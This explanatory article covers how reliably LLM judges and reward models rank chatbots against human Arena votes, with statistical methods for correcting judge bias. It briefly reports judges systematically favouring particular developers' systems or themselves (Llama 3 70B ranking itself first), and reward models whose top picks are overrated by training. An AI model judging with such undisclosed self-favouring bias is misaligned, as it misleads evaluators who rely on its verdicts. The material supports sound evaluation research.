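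Some judges report wider gaps between systems than voters do. When one system won about 80% of its Arena battles against another, Llama 3.1 405B tended to give it more than 90% of the wins. Gera and colleagues call such judges decisive, and the more decisive judges in their study tended to rank systems more accurately (a correlation of 0.55). The researchers could not determine whether the gaps were wider because voters disagree with one another or because the judges relied on cues that identify strong systems.

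A judge is not always steadier than a person. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compared judges with a held-out human rater on three software engineering benchmarks, measuring both against the remaining raters. The best judges scored lower than the human overall.

A judge that always picks the more popular response can also rank systems in the wrong order, because it ignores the size of each majority. If people prefer system A by 55 to 45 on 60% of prompts and system B by 90 to 10 on the rest, B wins 63% of the votes, but the judge gives A 60% of the battles.

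### Errors that favor one system

Now suppose the judge misses 40% of A's wins but only 30% of B's. With a true win rate of 55%, A's reported win rate is

0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 46.5%.

This judge matches 64.5% of votes, almost the same share as the random one, but it wrongly puts B ahead. More data makes this error look nearly certain to be correct. After 10,000 comparisons, the 46.5% win rate the judge gives A is seven standard errors below 50%.

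The judge's bias here is −8.5 points, which more than cancels A's 5-point lead. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that when a judge scores systems separately, its bias can change their ranking only if it differs between systems. If a judge agrees with the true scores at a rate r, its bias towards a given system can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only for systems whose true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 30 points when r is 85%. Most judges will do much better than this worst case, but leading systems often differ by only a few points.

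Dorner and colleagues also describe a case where the judge ranks systems in exactly the reverse order. The judge grades yes-or-no questions using its own answers, and every system is right wherever the judge is right. One system can beat another only by correctly answering more of the questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks each of those answers wrong, so the best system gets the lowest score. Real cases are less clear-cut, but the example shows why a judge may be least reliable on systems better than itself.

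### Five judges on the same 4,000 battles

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested whether systems keep the same ranking when the judge changes. They recorded their hypotheses and froze their analysis code before requesting any of the verdicts used in the results. From LMArena's 2025 release of Arena conversations, they took 4,000 battles between nine systems, covering 33 of the 36 possible pairs. They included only single-exchange battles in which the voter had picked a winner.

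Five language models judged every battle in both orders. If the two verdicts named different winners, or either was a tie, the result counted as a tie. Han and Kim then fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the judges' verdicts and to the votes and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If neither ranking has ties, the two rankings put a share (1 − τ)/2 of the pairs of systems in opposite order.

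| Judge | Cohen's kappa with votes | Estimated accuracy without ties | Kendall's tau | Pairs of systems reversed, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 70% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 69% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 64% | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 63% | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 54% | 0.17 | 15 |

Han and Kim predicted a median kappa below 0.6 and a median tau above 0.8, in line with the common view that judges can miss many votes and still rank systems well. The median kappa was 0.22, as predicted, but the median tau was only 0.67. Leaving out Luna raises the median tau to 0.78, still below 0.8.

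The kappas make the judges look worse than they are. The votes exclude ties, while the judges tied on 12% to 22% of battles, and every one of those ties counts as a mismatch. If votes and verdicts split evenly between the left and right responses, a judge that ties on a share t of battles and is right on a share a of the others has

κ = (1 − t)(2a − 1) / (1 + t).

Solving this for *a* gives the accuracies in the table. Flash-Lite's kappa of 0.30 corresponds to 70% accuracy on the battles where it picked a winner, which is about what the best LLM judges achieve on other Arena votes.

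### Random or systematic?

Nine systems are too few for tau to reveal what kind of errors a judge makes. For every judge, Han and Kim observed a tau within the range that random errors could produce.

Other results show that Luna's errors were not random. If they were, then at 54% accuracy a true win rate of 60% would appear as less than 51%, which would rarely be distinguishable from an even split with about 120 battles per pair. Yet Luna significantly favored one system in 14 of the 23 pairs where the votes showed a clear winner, and in seven of those 14 it favored the loser.

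The cause seems to be a preference for certain developers' systems. Luna, an OpenAI model, scored Anthropic's systems 24.5 percentage points higher than voters did. Three of the nine systems were Anthropic's, and voters ranked them seventh, eighth and ninth. Moving all three to the top would reverse 18 of the 36 pairs and reduce tau to zero.

The two larger Claude models also favored Anthropic's systems, Opus by 10 points and Sonnet by 7. Both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh. But Haiku, another Anthropic model, scored the company's systems 10 points lower than voters did. An evaluator therefore can't predict a judge's bias from the judge's maker alone.

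Haiku predicted voters' choices better than Opus and Sonnet, although it is smaller and cheaper. Han and Kim suggest that larger models' judgments may depend more on correctness and less on presentation, but they didn't test this. Luna's poor result may be partly due to running with reasoning turned off.

### What a second judge adds

An evaluator who has no human votes might check one judge's conclusion against that of a judge from another company. Han and Kim tried this with the three low-cost judges on the 23 pairs of systems for which voters had a clear favorite.

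| Judge | Pairs with a significant result | Results that matched voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

On average, a single judge's conclusions matched the voters' 80% of the time, and conclusions shared by two judges matched 90% of the time. All of the improvement came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite didn't help, because both were wrong about the same pair. Requiring Luna's agreement also left the evaluator with no conclusion on 15 of the 23 pairs.

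Disagreement between judges suggests that one of them may be unreliable, but not which one. Taking a majority vote of all five didn't solve the problem either, since its tau was 0.78, lower than that of either of the two best judges alone.

### How many verdicts are enough?

Han and Kim also drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 battles and recorded the smallest sample size at which at least 95% of samples favored the same system as the full set of votes. They did this for 23 pairs of systems in which the voters' win rate was at least 10 percentage points from 50%.

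| Source | 25 enough | 50 enough | 100 enough | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Haiku | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flash-Lite | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Opus | 14 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Luna | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite needed fewer verdicts than the voters needed votes, even though the comparison favors the voters because their samples came from the same votes that defined the right answer. For 25 verdicts to point the right way 95% of the time, a judge's win rate has to be around 65% or higher. The two judges' verdicts must therefore have shown wider gaps than the votes did on several pairs, as expected from a judge that usually picks the more popular response.

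For the other three judges, the pairs in the last column are those where the judge favored the wrong system or split its verdicts too evenly to rank the two. More verdicts would eventually resolve the close pairs, but not the ones the judge got wrong. Choosing a different judge would have helped more than collecting more verdicts, though finding the right one requires some human votes.

### When all the judges oppose the voter

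All three low-cost judges picked a winner in 2,351 battles. In 15.8% of these, all three disagreed with the voter. Han and Kim would expect 3.5% if the judges' disagreements with the voter were independent of each other.

When all three judges disagree with the voter, one vote per battle isn't enough to tell whether the judges share a bias or the vote was unusual. Arena's study of twelve judges has the same limitation. Two of Han and Kim's results suggest that unusual votes explain much of the disagreement. All three judges reached the same wrong conclusion about only one of the 23 pairs of systems, and they all disagreed with the voter less often when one system was clearly better.

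Judges also tend to err on the same items in tasks with a more settled answer. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 models on three tasks about whether one sentence follows from or explains another. All 32 disagreed with the human reference label on 38 items in one task, 8 in another and 4 in the third. Independent errors would produce far fewer than one such item per task. According to the paper, this could happen simply because some items are harder than others.

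Han and Kim's study was also limited to nine systems and one judging prompt, and the benefit of a second judge depended entirely on Luna. The researchers dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, although their reason was practical.

### Why other studies report higher correlations

Several studies report much closer agreement with Arena's rankings. Some of them use Spearman's correlation, the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. It is usually higher than Kendall's tau for the same rankings. In Han and Kim's study, a tau of 0.89 corresponded to a Spearman correlation of 0.97, and a tau of 0.67 corresponded to a Spearman correlation of 0.78.

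In *Decentralized Arena*, Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had language models judge one another. The resulting ranking of 66 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.974 with Arena's. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) reached 0.970 over 20 models from 2023 when they gave ten judges equal weight, and 0.996 when they weighted the judges differently.

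The choice of systems explains much of the difference. Xu and colleagues' models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which almost any reasonable judge can tell apart. Yin and colleagues' models ranged from OpenAI's o1 models to Llama 2 7B. They found that neighbors in their ranking won about half their comparisons against each other, so the difficult pairs were mostly adjacent, and swapping two neighbors barely changes a correlation over 66 models.

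A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the systems' true ratings follow a bell curve with standard deviation S. The judge adds its own bias to each system's rating, and these biases follow a bell curve with standard deviation b. With unlimited comparisons, the expected tau is

τ = (2/π) arctan(S / b).

If the size of the judge's bias, b, is fixed at 50 rating points, tau is 0.80 when the systems are widely spread, with an S of 150. It falls to 0.50 when S is 50 and to 0.30 when S is 25.

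A high correlation is easy to achieve over a wide range of systems. Yin and colleagues report that MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with Arena, although it doesn't involve judging chat responses. Better systems tend to do better at everything, so a judge could rank them well just by detecting general ability.

High correlations can also hide a large error about one system. When Llama 3 70B was the only judge of 15 models, it ranked itself first and its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, second. The full panel ranked them ninth and fourth. In *JuStRank*, most judges overrated Athene-70B and often ranked it first, while GPT-4-0613 ranked 27th among voters but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. *JuStRank* still reports taus as high as 0.83, though that figure comes from the best of several prompts and scoring methods for each judge.

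The scoring method can matter almost as much as the choice of judge. Gera and colleagues got better rankings when LLM judges scored each response separately than when they compared it with a response from GPT-4, although GPT-4o was an exception.

Pooling many judges doesn't necessarily remove bias. In simulations by Xu, Tan and colleagues, treating good and bad judges as equally reliable produced biased ratings, and additional data made them "more confidently wrong". Their remedy gives each judge k its own sensitivity, γ, in the Bradley–Terry model:

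P(judge k picks A over B) = σ(γₖ(s(A) − s(B))).

Here s is a system's strength. A judge with a γ near zero is practically guessing, so its verdicts count for little. On the 2023 Arena models, this weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first, where voters also ranked it. But the method estimates γ without human votes, from how closely a judge follows the ranking that best fits the whole panel, so if most judges share a bias, it will treat the biased judges as the reliable ones.

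### Comparing every system with the same model

Comparing every pair of systems takes many judgments, so popular benchmarks compare each system with one fixed model instead. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested this shortcut on 750 prompts and 22 fairly recent systems, using each system in turn as the fixed model. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the resulting rankings had an average tau of 0.48 with Arena's, which means that about 60 of the 231 pairs (26%) were in the opposite order.

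The shortcut caused little of this disagreement with Arena. The shortcut rankings had an average tau of 0.90 with the ranking DeepSeek-V3 produced by comparing all pairs, but that all-pairs ranking had a tau of only 0.50 with Arena's. Across the five judges in the study, the tau between the all-pairs ranking and Arena's ranged from 0.33 to 0.51.

Increasing the number of prompts from 50 to 750 made the all-pairs ranking more stable, but didn't raise its average correlation with Arena's much either. Random errors would have averaged out, so the remaining disagreement is probably systematic. Some of it may come from the prompts rather than the judge, because the benchmark consists of hard technical questions and creative writing, while Arena's overall ranking covers everything users ask. The systems may also have been closer in strength than those in the studies with high correlations.

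Choosing a poor comparison model made the rankings noticeably worse. The worst choice was o3, the strongest of the 22, with a tau of 0.32. It beat every other system on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts couldn't help rank the others. On average, two systems got different results against o3 on only 45% of prompts, compared with 61% against o3 Mini, the most informative choice.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts it takes to tell two systems apart. If one system does better on 55% of the informative prompts, meaning those that separate the two, detecting the difference 80% of the time with a one-sided test takes 617 informative prompts. That requires about 1,010 prompts in total if 61% are informative and 1,370 if 45% are, but the benchmark has only 750. They recommend a comparison model of middling strength, which makes better use of each prompt but can't correct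 a judge that prefers the wrong systems.

Agreement can be even lower when quality is largely a matter of taste. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared LLM judges with human panels on marketing ideas and found Spearman correlations of typically 0.35 or less. Switching judges often changed the order of the systems.

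## How should an evaluation use a judge with a weak signal?

An evaluator can run a judge on every comparison, collect human votes on a random sample, and use the votes to correct the judge's estimate. The corrected estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased, but its precision depends mostly on the number of votes. A judge that matches 65% of votes makes 1,000 votes about as informative as 1,100 votes without the judge. Such a judge is more useful before any votes exist, for example to decide which of many new systems deserve a full evaluation.

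### Correcting the judge with human votes

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often people prefer system A to system B. The judge compares the systems' responses to 10,400 prompts, and people vote on a random 400 of them. On those 400, A wins 54% of the votes but 45% of the judge's verdicts, so the judge underrates A by 9 points. On the other 10,000 prompts, A wins 46.5% of the judge's verdicts. Adding the 9 points gives an estimate that people prefer A 55.5% of the time.

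Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In symbols,

estimate = J + (v − j),

where J is A's win rate according to the judge on the pairs without votes, and v and j are A's win rates according to the voters and the judge on the pairs with votes. Because people voted on a random sample, J and j are equal on average, which leaves the true win rate.

The estimate can still be imprecise because the correction comes from only 400 pairs. Suppose the votes split about evenly and the judge misses 35% of each system's wins. Its error on a single pair is 1, −1 or 0, with a variance of 0.35, while a single vote has a variance of 0.25. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.0 points, compared with 2.5 for the 400 votes alone. With evenly split votes and equal miss rates for the two systems, the full correction is better than ignoring the judge only if the judge matches more than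 75% of votes.

The remedy is to give the judge less weight:

estimate = v + λ(J − j).

A λ of 0 ignores the judge, and a λ of 1 gives the full correction. With unlimited judge verdicts, the best λ is the covariance between votes and verdicts divided by the variance of the verdicts. The variance of the estimate is then

σ²(1 − ρ²) / n,

where σ² is the variance of a single vote, n is the number of votes, and ρ is the correlation between votes and verdicts. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same binary data if it treats the judge as a black box.

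When votes are balanced and the judge misses equal shares of both systems' wins, ρ follows directly from accuracy. Count a win for A as 1 and a win for B as −1. The product of a vote and a verdict is 1 when they match and −1 when they don't, so for a judge with accuracy a,

ρ = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1.

At 65% accuracy, ρ is 0.3, so each vote counts as 1/(1 − 0.09), or about 1.10 votes. With 400 votes, the standard error falls only from 2.5 points to 2.4.

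| Judge's accuracy | ρ | Value of 1,000 votes with the full correction | Value of 1,000 votes with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 625 | 1,042 |
| 65% | 0.3 | 714 | 1,099 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 833 | 1,190 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,333 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1,250 | 1,563 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 1,667 | 1,961 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2,500 | 2,778 |

Results on real votes are similar. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) used this method to estimate win rates between chatbots. It reduced the number of human votes needed by up to 12.2% with an existing judge, and by up to 24.8% with a judge fine-tuned on votes about other chatbots. The saving equals ρ², so in the balanced case these reductions imply judge accuracies of about 67% and 75%, which is roughly the range of good reward models on Arena votes.

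A judge that reports probabilities can be more useful than an equally accurate judge that only picks winners. Suppose people are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest. The best judge that always picks a winner matches 75% of votes, which makes 1,000 votes as useful as 1,333 would be without a judge. If it instead reports 50% on the evenly split pairs, its accuracy is the same (with half credit for ties), but the 1,000 votes are now as useful as 2,000. A reward model provides such probabilities through the Bradley–Terry formula, and Zhou and colleagues used them instead of picks.

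### Why more verdicts don't replace votes

Ten judge verdicts per human vote provide about 91% of the variance reduction possible from adding verdicts, so more verdicts barely help. The remaining uncertainty is about how the judge differs from people, and only more human votes can reduce it.

An evaluator could reduce the variance further by accepting some bias. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, developed such a method for training language models, and the same arithmetic applies to a win rate. If the judge's bias is B, the best weight for the human correction is

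B² / (B² + σ²(1 − ρ²)/n).

With 400 votes and a judge that has 65% accuracy and a bias of 1 point, this weight is only 0.15, and the typical error falls from 2.4 points to 0.9. But the evaluator has to know that the bias is small. An estimate of the bias from the same 400 votes has a standard error of about 3 points, so the evaluator would struggle to tell a bias of 1 point from one of 5. The method is therefore risky without good outside evidence about the bias.

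*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* takes another approach, which uses the judge's error rates directly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the rates of true and false positives into the estimate. In the simplest version of this idea, if the judge gives A a share t of the battles A really won and a share f of those B won, then

true win rate = (judge's win rate − f) / (t − f).

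If a judge with t = 60% and f = 30% gives A 46.5% of battles, A's true win rate is (46.5 − 30)/(60 − 30) = 55%. A weak judge's t and f are close together, so a small error in either one can change the result a lot. If the evaluator had estimated f as 33%, the calculated win rate would have been 50%.

### When the judge is no better than the system

Dorner and colleagues prove a further limit for evaluations where each answer passes or fails. If the judge's marks are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the system's answers are, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can therefore at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many answers it marks. The theorem applies when the evaluator labels a random sample and wants an unbiased estimate.

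ρ² depends on three numbers: the system's accuracy, how often the judge passes right answers, and how often it fails wrong ones. The proof holds the system's accuracy and the judge's overall accuracy fixed, which leaves one number free. Calculus then shows that ρ² is largest when the judge either passes every wrong answer or fails every wrong answer. It is at most 1/9 in the first case and approaches 0.5 in the second as the judge and the system both approach perfect accuracy.

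For example, suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge grades 90 of the 100 correctly. At best, the judge catches all 10 wrong answers, and its 10 mistakes are all right answers that it fails. Even then, only half of the 20 answers it fails are wrong. This gives a ρ² of 0.44, so 1,000 human labels used with the judge are worth 1,800 without it.

That is the best case, and high agreement doesn't guarantee any benefit. A judge that passed a random 90% of the answers would agree with the true marks 82% of the time and report the right average score, but its marks would be unrelated to which answers were right, so its ρ would be 0.

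In experiments with models from 2024, the judge more than doubled the value of the labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the gain was always less than a factor of two, though it came close for some systems. Judges have since become much better at checkable tasks, so they may no longer meet the theorem's assumptions. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the system it judges, the limit on the gain rises from two to four.

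The theorem often doesn't apply to votes between closely matched chatbots either, because a system's score is then its win rate, perhaps 55%, and a judge that matches 70% of votes exceeds that. The general formula still applies. By that formula, in a balanced comparison, a judge that only picks winners would have to match more than 85% of votes to double their value. Published accuracies on Arena votes are lower than this.

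### Ratings before the votes arrive

On July 30, 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives new models provisional ratings based on a reward model. Arena takes prompts and responses from recent battles and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both responses and converts the difference in scores into a probability that the new response would win. Arena then combines these probabilities with human votes on other models and fits the usual ratings, which puts the new model on the same scale as the rest. A rating takes less than an hour and carries an "AutoEval" label until enough people have voted.

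To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate models released afterwards. The resulting ranking correlated at over 0.98 with the ranking from votes. Correlations this high are easier to get when systems differ widely, so the results for individual pairs of models are more informative. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model in more than 90% of pairs whose ratings differed by over 10 points, and in all pairs whose ratings differed by over 15.

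These differences are small. On the usual Elo scale, a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of votes, and a 15-point lead means winning about 52.2%. Detecting a 51.4% win rate would take about 4,600 direct votes between two models. The test is also fair in an important respect, because the reward model had no votes about the new models.

Arena's announcement leaves out several details that an outside evaluator would need. It gives the reward model's accuracy on single votes only relative to LLM judges, although *DualEval* reports 75.3% for an in-house model. It says that ties and calibration need explicit treatment but doesn't explain how Arena handles them. It also doesn't break down errors by developer, and an average over 40 models could hide a consistent bias towards one company's style, like the bias that made GPT-6 Luna rank systems badly.

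A judge's past errors could help correct such a bias before any votes arrive. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) describes a method that compares a reward model's ratings of earlier systems with voters' ratings, and uses the differences to calibrate the estimate for a new system. Its tests include a reward model trained by Arena. The method assumes that the new system resembles the earlier ones, as if it had been picked at random from the same group. That assumption is doubtful for a system that has an unusual style or was trained to score well on a similar reward model.

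### Three different jobs

Frick and colleagues tested whether reward models that score well on PPE also produce chatbots that people like. They used each of nine reward models to train a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, the original chatbot generated 16 responses. The response each reward model scored highest became the "chosen" response, and a lower-ranked one became the "rejected" response. They trained each version on its pairs with direct preference optimization, then put all nine on Arena for six days in September 2024. The nine versions and three unmodified models received 12,190 votes in total.

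The table also covers two other uses of a reward model, recognizing correct answers and ranking existing systems. The ranking column gives Kendall's tau between the reward model's ranking of 20 systems and the voters' ranking.

| Reward model | Accuracy on votes | Accuracy on correctness | Ranking of systems, tau | Rating of the trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 0.82 | 1216 |
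| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 0.78 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 60% | 0.57 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 0.52 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 0.77 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 0.72 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 0.84 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 63% | 0.56 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 61% | 0.68 | 1172 |
| Longer response wins | 59.8% | 46% | 0.29 | — |

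The original chatbot's rating was 1178, so training with the best reward model raised it by 38 points, enough to win about 55% of votes against the original. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement.

Accuracy on votes was the best predictor of the trained chatbot's rating, and the benchmark's measures reached a correlation of 0.77 with that rating. But with only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The result also depends heavily on the two Athene models, which several of the same researchers helped build. In the table, the correlation between accuracy on votes and the final rating drops from 0.71 to 0.28 when those two models are removed. The experiment used one base model and one training method, and both sets of votes came from Arena, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

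A reward model's ability to rank systems had almost no correlation with the rating of the chatbot trained with it. Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the 20 systems best but was the least accurate on single votes, and training with it didn't improve the chatbot. This may be because a reward model can rank systems by the general quality of their writing, but in this kind of training it has to compare responses from the same chatbot.

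The length rule and ArmoRM differ by less than a point in how accurately they predict votes, yet ArmoRM ranks systems far better. The length rule always picks the longer response, so it consistently favors the same wordy systems and its errors don't cancel out. An evaluator should therefore test a judge on the task it will be used for, rather than rely on vote accuracy alone.

### When voters prefer the less accurate answer

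Votes can be the wrong target. On July 14, 2026, Arena introduced an optional leaderboard that combines votes with factual accuracy. Software extracts the claims in each response that a web search could check, and search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The response with the higher average probability wins the "factuality battle", and the margin grows with the gap between the averages.

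Arena then fits a single set of Bradley–Terry ratings by minimizing

(1 − w) × loss on votes + w × loss on factuality battles,

plus a small penalty that keeps the ratings stable. The default w is 25%. A response that makes no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true overall and beats one whose claims are false overall.

The audit covered about 130,000 ordinary text battles and more than 1.3 million claims, of which 87% were true. Models that voters preferred were only slightly more factual on average, and Arena calls the two measures "largely orthogonal". Most of the top models lost points as w increased. OpenAI's models generally rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed level. Style control couldn't have made this correction, because two answers with the same length and formatting can differ in how many of their claims are true.

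The factuality score also has weaknesses. It averages the truth of a response's claims, so a response with two true claims scores higher than one with 18 true claims and two false ones, even if the second is much more useful. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* acknowledges that the checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what is most useful to people. The choice of 25% is also a judgment about how much accuracy should count, which data can't settle.

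A reward model trained only on votes will learn to overlook the same mistakes that voters tend to overlook. Correcting it with more votes doesn't help, because prediction-powered inference only corrects the judge to match the labels, even where the labels are wrong. An evaluator who cares about correctness can use the same method with labels from fact-checkers, experts or software tests.

### Practical rules

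The evaluator should test the judge on the kind of pairs that the evaluation will contain, particularly close ones. Meta's helpfulness model was barely better than chance on the closest pairs, so accuracy on easy public examples would be a poor guide to how well a judge can compare two versions of one chatbot. A random sample of 400 votes measures accuracy to within about 5 points, and the evaluator can reuse those votes to correct for the judge's errors. Labeling only the pairs where the judge has low confidence would bias this simple correction, since its errors there are unlikely to be typical. The evaluator also needs a separate sample for each system unless there is good evidence that the judge makes similar errors on all of them.

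A judge's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the share of ties and how the evaluator counted them. Leaving out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the responses raised GPT-4's agreement with Arena votes by 23 points. For win rates, it is reasonable to count a tie as half a win for each side, as Zhou and colleagues do, and to apply this rule to both the votes and the judge's verdicts.

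The rule of always picking the longer response is easy to test, and a judge that scores 60% on votes like those in PPE barely beats it. The evaluator should also test the opposite rule, since the shorter of Claude 3 Haiku's programs was usually the correct one. If the goal is to rank systems, the evaluator should also rank them using the length rule, because the PPE results show that two judges with similar accuracy can be very different.

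An evaluation should show an LLM judge each pair in both orders, because some judges, such as Qwen 3 8B, consistently favor one position. Averaging the two verdicts turns a choice based only on position into a tie. This doubles the number of judge calls, but using the extra calls to repeat a single order would leave the bias in place. Reward models that score each response separately don't need a second run.

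Finally, a developer shouldn't evaluate a chatbot with the reward model that trained it. Training favors responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses raises the average score by 2.5 but the true quality by only 1.25. Evaluating with the same reward model would therefore show twice the real improvement.

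When a reward model has more candidate answers to choose from, the true quality of its choice can fall. Frick and colleagues had reward models choose among up to 32 answers to programming problems, and many began to pick worse programs as the number of candidates grew. A second reward model trained on similar votes may make some of the same errors, so human votes or software tests are a safer check on whether the chatbot has improved.
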